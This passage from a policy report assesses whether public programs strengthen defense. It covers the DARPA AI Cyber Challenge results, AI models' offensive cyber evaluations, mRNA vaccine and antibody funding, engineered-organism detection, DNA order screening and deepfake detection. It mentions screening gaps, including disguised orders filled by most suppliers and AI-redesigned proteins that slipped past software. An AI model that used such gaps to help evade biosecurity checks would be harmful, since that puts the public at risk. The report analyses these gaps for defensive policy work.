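|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 | 38% |
| Security repair agent | 57 | 26 | 46% |

Many of the wrong fixes hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would limit the number of repetitions without correcting the error that caused the loop. Other wrong fixes blocked one route to the flaw and left another open, or changed what the program did. One fix stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures.

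A wrong fix can be worse than none if it leads the maintainer to believe the flaw is gone. The better contest systems made fewer such errors. About 84% of Team Atlanta's fixes and 79% of Trail of Bits' were accurate, compared with 32% of Theori's. The organizers tested each fix against every team's proofs for that flaw, which is stricter than testing it against one. But they did not score fixes by the reviewers' fuller standard of correctness, so some of the 43 successful fixes may also be wrong.

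### How much the language models contributed

Most teams relied on language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were improving their models anyway for commercial reasons. If the teams' results came mostly from these models, the prize may have changed little, because software developers could have bought the same models without it.

Language models clearly helped the finalists' systems, which proved 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models, which can work out from the code what kind of input a program will accept. One team, FuzzingBrain, used only ordinary fuzzing and language models and still found several of the 22.

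The two baseline agents show how well a purchased model could repair flaws with little extra engineering. Together they correctly fixed 36 of the 63 planted flaws, at a cost of about $340 for language models. The seven finalists' systems, which teams had spent two years building, fixed 43, only seven more. These included 27 of the 36 that the agents fixed and 16 that neither agent could fix.

That comparison is unfair to the finalists, who usually had to find and prove a flaw before they could repair it. The agents received the proofs, and people spent two person-weeks weeding out their wrong fixes by hand. Trail of Bits came second even though it deliberately avoided the most advanced reasoning models. The firm broke each job into small steps and used a model only where ordinary tools fell short. The prize's main contribution seems to have been this kind of work, which connects a model to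 tools that check its output.

The models, the systems and the tasks all changed between the semifinal and the final, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. DARPA could have separated the effects of the models and the systems by running the 2024 systems on the 2025 tasks twice, once with the old models and once with the new ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar comparison for future contests, in which the organizers would enter a simple system of their own.

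### Who uses the results

Unlike many research programs, the contest continued to pay after the final. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems to find and fix flaws in important real software, with up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 per team. By the time this offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Several teams have also published their own totals, which may overlap with the 83:

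| Finalists | Flaws found after the final | Projects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, under the bonus scheme | 83 | More than 30 | $830,000 in prizes |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | Maintainers confirmed 43 and fixed 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 | Maintainers fixed 9 and confirmed 8 more |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Linux and others | Not stated |

People who write widely used software are adopting work from the contest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now hosts two of the resulting projects and runs a group to help maintainers use them, according to Woeste.

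Critical infrastructure operators have been much slower to adopt these systems. Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organizations. Some organizations did not understand how the system would work with their equipment, others thought their own staff were good enough, and some wanted to go ahead but could not get permission. Another contest for better technology would not remove these obstacles, because none of them is a shortage of technology.

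The most successful work with infrastructure so far is a project in which Trail of Bits and the US health department look for flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build a new system for it because the contest had used source code, the form in which people write programs. Researchers usually get a device's software only as compiled code, the form that the machine runs, which is harder for language models to read. The 2016 contest had used compiled code. DARPA's switch to source code helped open-source projects but made the contest's systems less suited to devices in the hospitals that ARPA-H had joined the contest to protect.

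Hospitals also depend on the last step, installing the fix. An ARPA-H official, Jen Roberts, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that health-care organizations take 491 days on average to patch their software. The contest's systems needed 45 minutes to write a fix. If a software maker had been taking 30 days to write a fix and a hospital 491 days to install it, cutting the 30 days to 45 minutes would reduce the total from 521 days to 491, or by about 6%. Health care is an extreme case, but only 32% of UK businesses have a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, according to British government figures in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*.

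Faster discovery can make such organizations less safe for a time, because attackers learn about flaws from published fixes. A hospital that runs code affected by one of the 83 discoveries may remain exposed to a publicly known flaw for more than a year.

### Whether defenders gained on attackers

By 2026 the best-known tools for finding flaws came from private companies. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that its AI system had found all 12 previously unknown flaws that the OpenSSL project announced at one time. OpenSSL is the encryption library behind much of the internet. The finalists' systems had searched it in the 2025 final, though only for up to 12 hours, and none of the 25 real flaws on the list was in OpenSSL.

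Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release to the public because the model was so good at finding serious flaws. It gave selected organizations early access so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. A funder might want this kind of restricted release for a dual-use tool, but in this case a company chose the defenders. The US National Security Agency had access in the spring of 2026, but CISA, the agency that helps civilian infrastructure protect itself, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). OpenAI likewise offered its GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted experts, as reported in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

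Early access helps only until attackers get a comparable model. They could do so through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cybersecurity tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. AISI cautions that this does not show how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. If they take 10 months, and a defender with early access finds and repairs a flaw on the first day, a hospital that needs 491 days to install the repair would still be exposed for about six months after attackers caught up. If they take 6 months, it would be exposed for about ten months.

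AI also gets better at attacking while the hospital waits. AISI measures how much time a human expert would need for the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would grow almost elevenfold in 491 days. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend.

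AISI also tests whether models can break into simulated company networks on their own. Mythos Preview was the first to complete one of these attacks and GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI notes that its test networks lack active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts, so these results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

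Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges that involve finding new flaws in real systems, compared with 17% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class.

These tests show how quickly offensive capabilities are improving, but they do not measure the offense-defense balance because they include no working defense. The same models can also find and repair flaws, and the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of frontier models in the government's own cyber defense. No comparable series tracks how quickly hospitals or water plants are fixing their flaws, so nobody can say whether defenders as a whole have gained.

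### Preparation or a short-lived lead

People who took part in the contest think it prepared defenders for models like Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced that model, Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". The finalists already knew how to confirm an AI system's findings and test its repairs, and their tools were free. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model and learn little. However, Brunson's firm offers an alternative to such models, and Team Atlanta's contest system cost about $103,000 to run in the final.

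The best evidence for this view is a project that Trail of Bits began with OpenAI in June 2026, in which its experts use GPT-5.5-Cyber to find flaws in open-source software and then help the maintainers fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the project found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 software projects in its first week. The finalists had taken months to find 83 flaws under the bonus scheme. A raw bug count is a looser measure than a count of confirmed flaws, but the difference in speed is large.

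The same project also supports the opposite view, that private models overtook the systems built for the prize. Trail of Bits owned the system that came second in DARPA's contest, yet it used a newer commercial model to search on this scale. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools found most of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed, which also suggests that the public systems did not stay ahead in finding flaws. AI companies would have built such models without DARPA, since a model that writes good code also tends to be good at finding errors in it.

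The two views are compatible if they concern different parts of the job. Private models have probably overtaken the contest's systems at finding flaws. As these models produce more reports, the limit becomes the supply of people and software that can tell a real flaw from a plausible but false one, write a repair that a maintainer will accept, and get it installed. The prize trained some of those people and paid for some of that software. It is unknown how much sooner they were ready because of the prize, and Trail of Bits and Theori were established security companies that might have done similar work without it.

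Premise 4 therefore holds only in part. Open-source maintainers use the results, but few infrastructure operators do, and no one has shown that the results helped defenders catch up with attackers. DARPA's experience suggests that a funder could achieve more by rewarding the step that holds defenders back. The 2025 rules rewarded repairing a flaw more than finding one, and teams built systems that could make repairs. A later prize could pay only once a hospital is running the repaired software, with a larger payment if that happens within 30 days. The $570,000 left in the bonus pot would cover 114 such payments of $5,000. Entrants would then have to deal with permissions, old equipment and worried administrators, which no team had to do in Las Vegas.

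## Biosecurity programs for vaccines, antibodies and spotting engineered organisms

Hospitals install many software patches months late, whereas COVID-19 vaccines reached billions of people within a year or so. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that these vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year. Premise 4, that people use publicly funded protection and that it gains on offense, therefore looks stronger in biosecurity than in cybersecurity. But it is less clear how much the early defense programs contributed to this success. The evidence also comes from a virus that US intelligence agencies judge was not developed as a weapon, and a deliberate attack could be harder to stop.

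### DARPA's early bet on RNA

A traditional vaccine exposes the immune system to a weakened virus or a piece of one. An mRNA vaccine instead delivers genetic instructions that the body's cells briefly use to make the viral protein. To adapt the vaccine to a new disease, a manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process. This adaptability appealed to DARPA because soldiers often go to places with diseases for which no vaccine exists.

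The agency began investing in such vaccines in 2011 under a program called ADEPT (Autonomous Diagnostics to Enable Prevention and Therapeutics) (DARPA, 2020). That year it selected a $33.1 million project by the German company CureVac and two French partners (CureVac, 2011). CureVac received another $2.8 million in July 2014, according to a federal notice (SAM Daily, 2014). The American company Moderna received $700,000 in March 2013 and, that October, a grant of up to $24.6 million over as many as five years (Fierce Biotech, *Moderna lands $25M grant to develop its RNA platform against infectious diseases*).

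The October award was to develop what Moderna (2013) described as "antibody-producing drugs" against infectious diseases and engineered biological threats, not a vaccine. Antibodies are proteins the immune system uses to recognize and block a virus. A vaccine can take weeks to produce enough of them, but a drug that causes cells to make a particular antibody could protect someone almost at once, though only for a limited time.

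According to DARPA's *ADEPT : PROTECT*, the agency paid for basic research from 2013 to 2016, which showed that the method protected animals against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. It then paid Moderna to test the drug in monkeys and manufacture it to regulatory standards. Moderna funded the first human trial itself, in 22 healthy volunteers, and reported in 2019 that they had produced protective levels of the antibody.

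DARPA overstates this trial's importance by calling it the first human trial of an RNA vaccine. The trial tested an antibody, and Lalani and colleagues date the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine to 2013, when CureVac tested one against rabies. DARPA also funded CureVac, so it can reasonably claim to have supported the field early.

The technology was very fast in 2020. Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence on January 11, and Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, designed a vaccine within two days, according to the Austrian Institute's *The mRNA Vaccine Makers Got Rich*. The first volunteer received it on March 16, 65 days after the sequence appeared. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it on December 18, so more than three-quarters of the time between sequence and authorization was spent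 testing the vaccine in people and reviewing the results.

### The 60-day goal

DARPA's next program, the Pandemic Prevention Platform (P3), asked four teams for technology that could produce a treatment within 60 days of identifying a virus. The treatment had to start protecting people within three days, according to IEEE EMBS's *From “ridiculous” DARPA challenge to COVID-19 prevention and treatment*. The teams came from Duke University, Vanderbilt University, AstraZeneca and the Canadian company AbCellera. AbCellera (2018) announced a four-year contract worth up to $30 million.

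They practiced on influenza, Zika and MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. When COVID-19 appeared two years into the program, all four switched to it and found antibodies in less than 90 days. DARPA says this traditionally takes several years.

AbCellera's antibody, bamlanivimab, became the program's best-known result. The company received a blood sample at the end of February 2020 and identified more than 1,000 candidate antibodies. The drugmaker Eli Lilly developed one of them, which entered phase 2 trials on June 17, according to SynBioBeta's *Engineered Human Therapies*. The FDA authorized it on November 9 for people with mild or moderate COVID-19 who were at high risk of getting worse. In a care-home trial, it reduced the risk of symptomatic COVID-19 by up to 80%.

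That was quick, but getting from blood sample to authorization still took over eight months, about four times the 60-day target. The last 145 days came after phase 2 trials had begun. Even if AbCellera had found its antibody instantly, patients would have waited most of that time. The program sped up discovery, which was no longer the slowest step, much as faster software repairs would still be delayed at the hospitals that take 491 days to install them.

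Bamlanivimab did not stay useful for long. Resistant variants rose from about 5% of the viruses sequenced by American laboratories in mid-January 2021 to about 20% in mid-March, according to the FDA. The agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) explains why it withdrew authorization for the use of bamlanivimab on its own on April 16, 158 days after granting it. The FDA had by then authorized a combination with a second antibody, but it later revoked that authorization too. An antibody that AstraZeneca licensed from Vanderbilt's team lasted longer, with about 13 months of authorized use in the United States from December 2021.

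P3 also seems to have gained little time over its closest rival. Regeneron, an American company outside the program, received authorization for its COVID-19 antibodies on November 21, 12 days after bamlanivimab. This suggests that patients would have had an antibody treatment in November 2020 without P3, though in smaller quantities when supplies were short. Regeneron had public money from another agency, so its example does not show that private companies would have succeeded without government funding.

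### Three companies and what DARPA added

Many accounts of DARPA's successes include the mRNA vaccines. To find what would not have happened without the program's money (its additionality), one can compare Moderna and CureVac, which DARPA funded early, with BioNTech, a German company that developed its vaccine with Pfizer and does not appear among ADEPT's recipients.

| Company | DARPA money before 2020 | Other public support before 2020 | First COVID-19 vaccine trial | Result of the main trial |
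|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Up to $25.3 million | $148 million for a Zika vaccine (in 2022 dollars) | March 2020 | Over 90% effective |
| CureVac | Share of a $33.1 million project, plus $2.8 million | Founder trained in a publicly funded research center | June 2020 | 48% effective |
| BioNTech | None known | At least €4.4 million in German grants and a €50 million EU loan | April 2020 | Over 90% effective |

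Early DARPA money was not enough to make CureVac's vaccine succeed. The company had worked on mRNA for longer than Moderna, but its vaccine was far less effective than its rivals', as Fortune (2021) reported. CureVac withdrew it from European review on October 11, 2021, according to EMA's *CureVac’s COVID-19 vaccine (CVnCoV)*. The company blamed the vaccine's low efficacy on new variants of the virus, but many scientists point to a chemical change that Moderna and BioNTech made to their RNA and CureVac did not. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had developed this change at the University of Pennsylvania, so NIH-funded basic research may have mattered more here than DARPA's funding.

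Germany's government made the same bet with a different tool, agreeing in June 2020 to buy a €300 million stake in CureVac. According to a German parliament document, the government said the investment would speed up the vaccine and let the company realize its technology's potential, and later added that a strong biotechnology industry was an important national interest. CureVac was the only one of the three companies whose vaccine failed. That is a normal risk of venture investment, and nobody knew in June 2020 which vaccine would work, but a commitment to buy vaccines from all three would have paid only for those that worked.

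BioNTech shows that DARPA money was not necessary either, though the company did have public money. *Coronavirus Vaccine Demonstrates the Long-Term Value of Knowledge-Driven Basic Research*, from the German Research Foundation (DFG), traces the company's mRNA technology to a cancer project that received over €300,000 between 2006 and 2008. The German research ministry then gave founder Uğur Şahin's university group €1.2 million and BioNTech €2.9 million, according to GO-Bio's *Development of innovative vaccines against cancer*. The DFG also mentions other federal grants without giving amounts. The European Investment Bank's *A breakthrough vaccine against COVID-19* reports that the bank lent the company €50 million for cancer treatments in December 2019.

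Private investors gave BioNTech far more than the €4.4 million it received in known grants. It raised €150 million when it started in 2008 and €225 million in a later round, according to GO-Bio's *BioNTech sets exclamation mark*. Together, the two rounds were about 85 times the grants. Moderna also received far more from private sources. AstraZeneca agreed to pay Moderna $240 million in March 2013, seven months before the main DARPA award, and Moderna's stock market listing in 2018 raised about $600 million.

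The Austrian Institute, which favors free markets, sees these companies as a private success. It notes that Karikó could not find a secure job in public research and that BioNTech was the first to give her one. Lalani and colleagues, however, point out that BioNTech's vaccine depended on licensed technology from research that US taxpayers had funded. Both points are fair, since public money paid for many of the discoveries and private money built companies that could run large trials. In *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, Okuyama (2022) compares both firms with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. He attributes their speed to government support and years of research and clinical experience with other diseases. *mRNA and Adenoviral Vector Vaccine Platforms Utilized in COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that Moderna had run nine trials of infectious disease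 vaccines by the end of 2019.

The best clue to what DARPA added is timing. Moderna started its trial more than five weeks before BioNTech, but the FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11, a week before Moderna's. Even if Moderna would not have existed without DARPA, which is unlikely, Americans would have had their first mRNA vaccine on the same day. They would have had fewer doses in the following months, when supply was the main limit, so DARPA may still have saved many lives. It may also have helped indirectly, since Lalani and colleagues think ADEPT sent "a strong guiding signal" that the US government considered the technology worth funding, though it is hard to tell whether investors in Germany noticed.

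An inexpensive program can be worth funding even if the funder isn't confident it will speed up a vaccine. DARPA spent about $72 million on mRNA vaccine technology before 2020. If that spending had a 1% chance of bringing the Covid vaccines forward by a month, and the extra month would have saved 500,000 lives, the expected benefit was 5,000 lives, at $14,400 each. Both the 1% and the 500,000 are invented, though the second is well below the monthly average implied by 20 million deaths prevented in a year. By that standard, DARPA's ADEPT program was an excellent use of money, whether or not it changed the outcome.

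### The much larger spending of 2020

Lalani and colleagues went through grants and contracts from 1985 to March 2022 to separate the US government's early research funding for the vaccines from the money it spent during the pandemic. Accounts that credit the government with the vaccines often combine the two. The study's totals are in 2022 dollars and cover only mRNA vaccines. In the table, BARDA is the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays for the later development of drugs and vaccines for emergencies.

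| Period | Purpose | Millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | NIH research and trials | 116 | 0.4% |
| Before 2020 | BARDA award to Moderna for a Zika vaccine | 148 | 0.5% |
| Before 2020 | DARPA awards to CureVac and Moderna | 72 | 0.2% |
| 2020 to March 2022 | Clinical trials | 2,258 | 7.1% |
| 2020 to March 2022 | Manufacturing and further research | 108 | 0.3% |
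| 2020 to March 2022 | Purchases of about 2 billion doses | 29,210 | 91.5% |

About 1% of the money came before the pandemic. The researchers consider their pre-pandemic figure a substantial underestimate because it excludes $5.9 billion of NIH grants that were only indirectly related. Even so, a research program like ADEPT was a small part of the effort to get vaccines to people.

Unlike the research grants, the purchases let companies build up production during the trials instead of afterwards, because the government ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. *Which roads lead to access?* reports that Pfizer accepted no public grants but that its vaccine with BioNTech benefited from advance purchases.

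It is less clear how much difference Germany's largest grant made. The Bundestag's *Förderung von Forschung und Entwicklung eines Impfstoffes gegen SARS-CoV-2* records that the research ministry approved €375 million for BioNTech on September 9, 2020, and backdated it to February. When the ministry approved the grant, the main trial had already been running for six weeks. The grant can't have caused the decision to develop the vaccine, but the company may have spent more freely because it expected the money, and it could use the grant to expand production.

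COVID-19 vaccines were widely used where they were well supplied. About 92% of fully vaccinated Americans received an mRNA vaccine. But rich countries with 14% of the world's population bought 51% of the early doses, and after two years of the pandemic fewer than 35% of Africans had received any COVID-19 vaccine. This is the same kind of uptake problem the small hospital has, because the technology worked but many people who needed it could not get it.

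### Telling engineered organisms from natural ones

If investigators could quickly tell that an organism had been engineered, and by whom, they could respond sooner and might deter some attackers. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a program called FELIX (Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators) to develop tests for engineered organisms. In October 2022, IARPA announced two tools from the program, a laboratory device from the non-profit engineering company Draper and analysis software from Ginkgo Bioworks.

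Another FELIX contractor, Raytheon BBN, built GUARDIAN, a system that combines several detection methods because no single one is reliable enough. *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler et al., 2024) describes a blind test in which GUARDIAN detected inserted DNA in 13 target organisms, with so few false positives that no expert had to review its results.

A test for engineered organisms needs a low rate of false alarms because almost all the organisms it checks will be natural. As an invented example, suppose a test catches 99% of engineered organisms and wrongly flags 1% of natural ones, and that 1 in 10,000 samples is engineered. Out of a million samples, the test would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Even the correct alarms would usually lead to something harmless, such as a modified crop or an escaped laboratory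 yeast, because the test can't distinguish organisms engineered with hostile intent from the rest.

The best-known use of FELIX came early in the pandemic, when its researchers compared the new coronavirus's genome with those of other organisms. They found no genes inserted from another species, which contradicted a claim then circulating online. The result could not settle whether the virus reached people from an animal or through a laboratory accident. IARPA has not published how often intelligence or health agencies use the tools.

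Identifying who designed an engineered organism is a separate problem. In 2020 the non-profit altLabs ran the Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, with $60,000 in prizes. Teams received tens of thousands of DNA sequences that laboratories had designed and shared, and had to predict which of about 1,300 laboratories each new sequence came from. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winners named the right laboratory about 80% of the time and included it among their ten best guesses about 95% of the time. This was a large gain for a small prize, with both figures roughly ten percentage points better than the previous best model.

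The task was easier than a real investigation would be, because every named laboratory had openly shared earlier designs that the models could use for comparison. A secret weapons program would have shared nothing, so a model that must choose from a list of known laboratories could pick an innocent one. Crook and colleagues also measured how well the models could confidently rule laboratories out, which may be more useful in practice. Narrowing a list of 1,300 suspects to 50 helps investigators who have other evidence, while a single name that is wrong 20% of the time could start a diplomatic crisis. There is no well-documented case of investigators relying on such a model.

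### Screening DNA orders

Defenders can act earlier by screening DNA orders. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from companies that can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is before shipping it. IARPA's Fun GCAT program (Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats), which began in 2017, funded software that assesses what a piece of DNA does and whether it could be dangerous. Two of the contractors, Raytheon BBN and Battelle, turned their work into screening products for DNA suppliers.

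Screening orders for synthetic DNA is more widely adopted than most tools in this field, but suppliers have little commercial reason to do it because it costs them money, slows legitimate orders and mainly benefits people who are not their customers. An industry group whose members agree to screen has said they account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. A determined attacker would look for a supplier in the other 20%, so coverage matters more than the average quality of the screening software.

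Screening is also uneven among the suppliers that take part. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders that should have raised an alarm, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The software's makers, including Raytheon BBN and Battelle, updated it before the paper was published, and the updated tools caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to work. It is encouraging that defenders saw this weakness first, though only suppliers that install the update benefit.

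Governments can close the gap in screening coverage by attaching conditions to research funding. In 2024 the White House told recipients of federal research money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen, starting in spring 2025. In May 2025, days after the rule was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening mandatory in the EU. A purchasing rule costs a government very little and creates the demand that Fun GCAT's software otherwise lacks.

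### When a funder says no

A research agency can also reduce risk by refusing to pay for dangerous work. In March 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organization, asked DARPA for $14.2 million for a project called DEFUSE. EcoHealth and its partners, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology, wanted to find bat coronaviruses that might infect people, alter and study some of them, and vaccinate wild bats. The project was meant to protect people, as was the DARPA program they applied to, which aimed to stop animal viruses before they reached humans.

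DARPA rejected the proposal. Its reviewers saw strengths in it, but objected that it did not properly address the risk that the work could make a virus more dangerous. They also criticized the scientific plan and the proposal's treatment of ethical and legal questions. The documents became public in 2021, after a group of amateur investigators obtained them.

This is the kind of judgment that premise 1 requires, made on a single project before the agency had paid for any of it. It is weaker evidence than it first appears because safety was only one of several objections, and the agency left open funding parts of the work later. A refusal also blocks only one source of money. People who suspect that COVID-19 began in a laboratory have asked whether some of the work went ahead with other funding, and no public evidence has settled the matter. One funder's refusal would have had more effect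 if every major funder had applied the same test.

### The cancellation of mRNA projects

Public funders can also withdraw support from protection that works. In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services canceled awards of up to $766 million for Moderna's pandemic flu vaccines. On August 5 it announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to safer and broader methods. The department had already announced a $500 million program to develop vaccines from whole inactivated viruses, a much older technique.

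Kennedy was right that protection against catching COVID-19 faded as the virus changed, but protection against severe illness held up much better. The main reason to want mRNA in an emergency is speed, because manufacturers can change an mRNA sequence faster than they can grow and inactivate a new virus. A broad vaccine that already covered the next virus would be better still, but nobody has one, and cutting mRNA before one exists would slow the response to a new virus.

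Other funders have replaced only a little of the canceled funding. In December 2025 CEPI, an international coalition funded by governments and foundations, offered Moderna up to $54.3 million to continue developing its pandemic influenza vaccine, about 7% of the value of the canceled awards. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company had no plans to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials because of opposition to vaccines among US officials. In February the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, then reversed its decision about a week later. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, warned in March that increased scrutiny of this research could threaten decades of progress.

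This discourages private investment, the opposite of the signal DARPA sent in 2011. A company planning a vaccine for an emergency expects a government to be its main customer, so it will hesitate if the government might change its mind before the trials finish. To get private partners to prepare for rare disasters, a funder has to be predictable for longer than one administration, and neither DARPA's short programs nor BARDA's contracts guarantee that.

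### Whether protection is gaining as AI improves

AI has made the question more urgent because it may be increasing the number of people capable of a biological attack, and no vaccine program directly reduces that number. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These inconclusive tests don't prove that the models are dangerous, and making a weapon also takes practical skills that a chatbot can't supply.

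The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test AI models for dangerous biological abilities. ARPA-H funds APECx, which uses computers to design vaccines against whole families of viruses, and BREATHE, which develops systems that monitor and clean indoor air. CEPI wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. In 2020, Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

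Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, doubts that this would be fast enough against a deliberate release. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he argues that a new pandemic virus could spread too quickly for vaccines to stop it, especially if someone released it in several places at once. Suppose doctors notice an outbreak when 100 people are infected, and infections double every 5 days. If nothing slowed the spread, 100 days would allow 20 doublings, or about 105 million infections. P3's 60-day target would still allow 12 doublings, or about 410,000 infections, before the first dose. Defenders also have to be ready at all times and in every country, because an attacker can choose when and where to begin.

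Esvelt recommends early detection, good protective equipment for essential workers and cleaner indoor air, all of which work before anyone understands the virus. If these measures lengthened the doubling time in the example from 5 days to 10, there would be about 100,000 infections after 100 days, a thousandth as many, and the vaccine would arrive in time to protect almost everyone. So a fast vaccine and broad physical protection are worth much more together than alone.

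Broad protection also has an advantage that software repair lacks. An attacker with ten software flaws needs only one that still works, but an epidemic shrinks as soon as each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If a virus would normally spread from each person to 3 others, and defenders block a share *c* of those infections, the epidemic dies out when

3 × (1 − *c*) < 1

which requires *c* to be more than two-thirds. Filters that stop half of all infections and masks that stop 40% of the rest would bring the number down to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Neither measure has to be close to perfect. They do have to cover the places where people infect one another, including homes, which public programs rarely reach, and a more contagious virus would raise the threshold.

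On this evidence, protective technology has improved a great deal since 2011, and attackers have gained almost nothing from it, since neither a vaccine factory nor an air filter helps anyone make a weapon. It is less clear whether people are safer, because the United States has cut its fastest method of making vaccines, DNA screening still has gaps, and nobody tracks whether AI is helping attackers faster than these programs help defenders. Premise 4 holds for the COVID-19 vaccines, which governments bought by the billion. It is still largely unproven for air cleaning and DNA screening, where the tools exist but no government has yet bought or required them on anything like that scale.

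## Media forensics programs for detecting faked images, video and sound

Media forensics is the study of whether an image, video or recording is genuine. It is a hard test for premise 4, that people use publicly funded protection and that this protection improves faster than offense. Unlike an air filter, which can remove a virus that nobody has identified yet, a detector of fake images often misses fakes from generators that were not in its training data.

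Fakes can make people believe in something that never happened. In March 2022, for example, a video seemed to show Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. Fakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine footage, which the law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney call the "liar's dividend". The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023) describes a case in Gabon, where opponents of President Ali Bongo claimed that a video meant to show him in good health was a deepfake, an AI forgery. They later used this claim to help justify an attempted coup. Outside experts could not tell whether the video was genuine. A useful forensic tool therefore has to confirm that real footage is genuine as well as detect fakes.

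### How detectors recognize fakes

Some clues that an image is fake are in its pixels. A camera's sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise in each photo, which editing can disturb, and many image generators leave regular traces when they enlarge a small image into a full-sized one. Other clues are physical, such as shadows that fall in inconsistent directions. Detectors can also look for errors of meaning, such as a face with mismatched earrings or a sunny sky over a city where it rained all day.

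According to its *SemaFor* page, DARPA had particular hopes of detecting fakes by their errors of meaning. Forgers can often fool a detector that relies on statistical traces by using a little more data or computing power. But to avoid errors of meaning, they would have to get every detail of a scene right, while a defender needs to find only one mistake. This reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the attacker needs to find only one flaw.

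The detector's advantage shrinks quickly as generators improve. Suppose a scene has 20 details that a detector can check, and a generator gets each one right with probability *q*. The chance that it gets all 20 right is *q*²⁰, which is 12% if *q* is 0.90 but 82% if *q* is 0.99. Genuine photos can also contain oddities, such as mismatched earrings. If each of the 20 checks wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos, the detector will flag about 18% of them.

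Most current detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of real and fake images to find the patterns that best separate the two. If all the fakes come from a few generators, the network may learn the traces of those generators instead of features common to all fakes. A newer generator leaves different traces, so the detector has little evidence to use. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of one detector that had the same design but different training images, and found average accuracies of 66%, 63% and 57%.

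### DARPA's two programs

DARPA's first program, Media Forensics (MediFor), began in 2016. Its tools scored how trustworthy each photo or video looked, and other software combined the scores so that analysts could start with the most suspicious items, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. MediFor's researchers also modeled how prominent people, such as the president, move their heads and faces. This method depends less on knowing which generator made a fake, because it checks whether the person in the video moves as they normally do. But it needs plenty of genuine footage of the person, which rules out most of the people a forger might impersonate.

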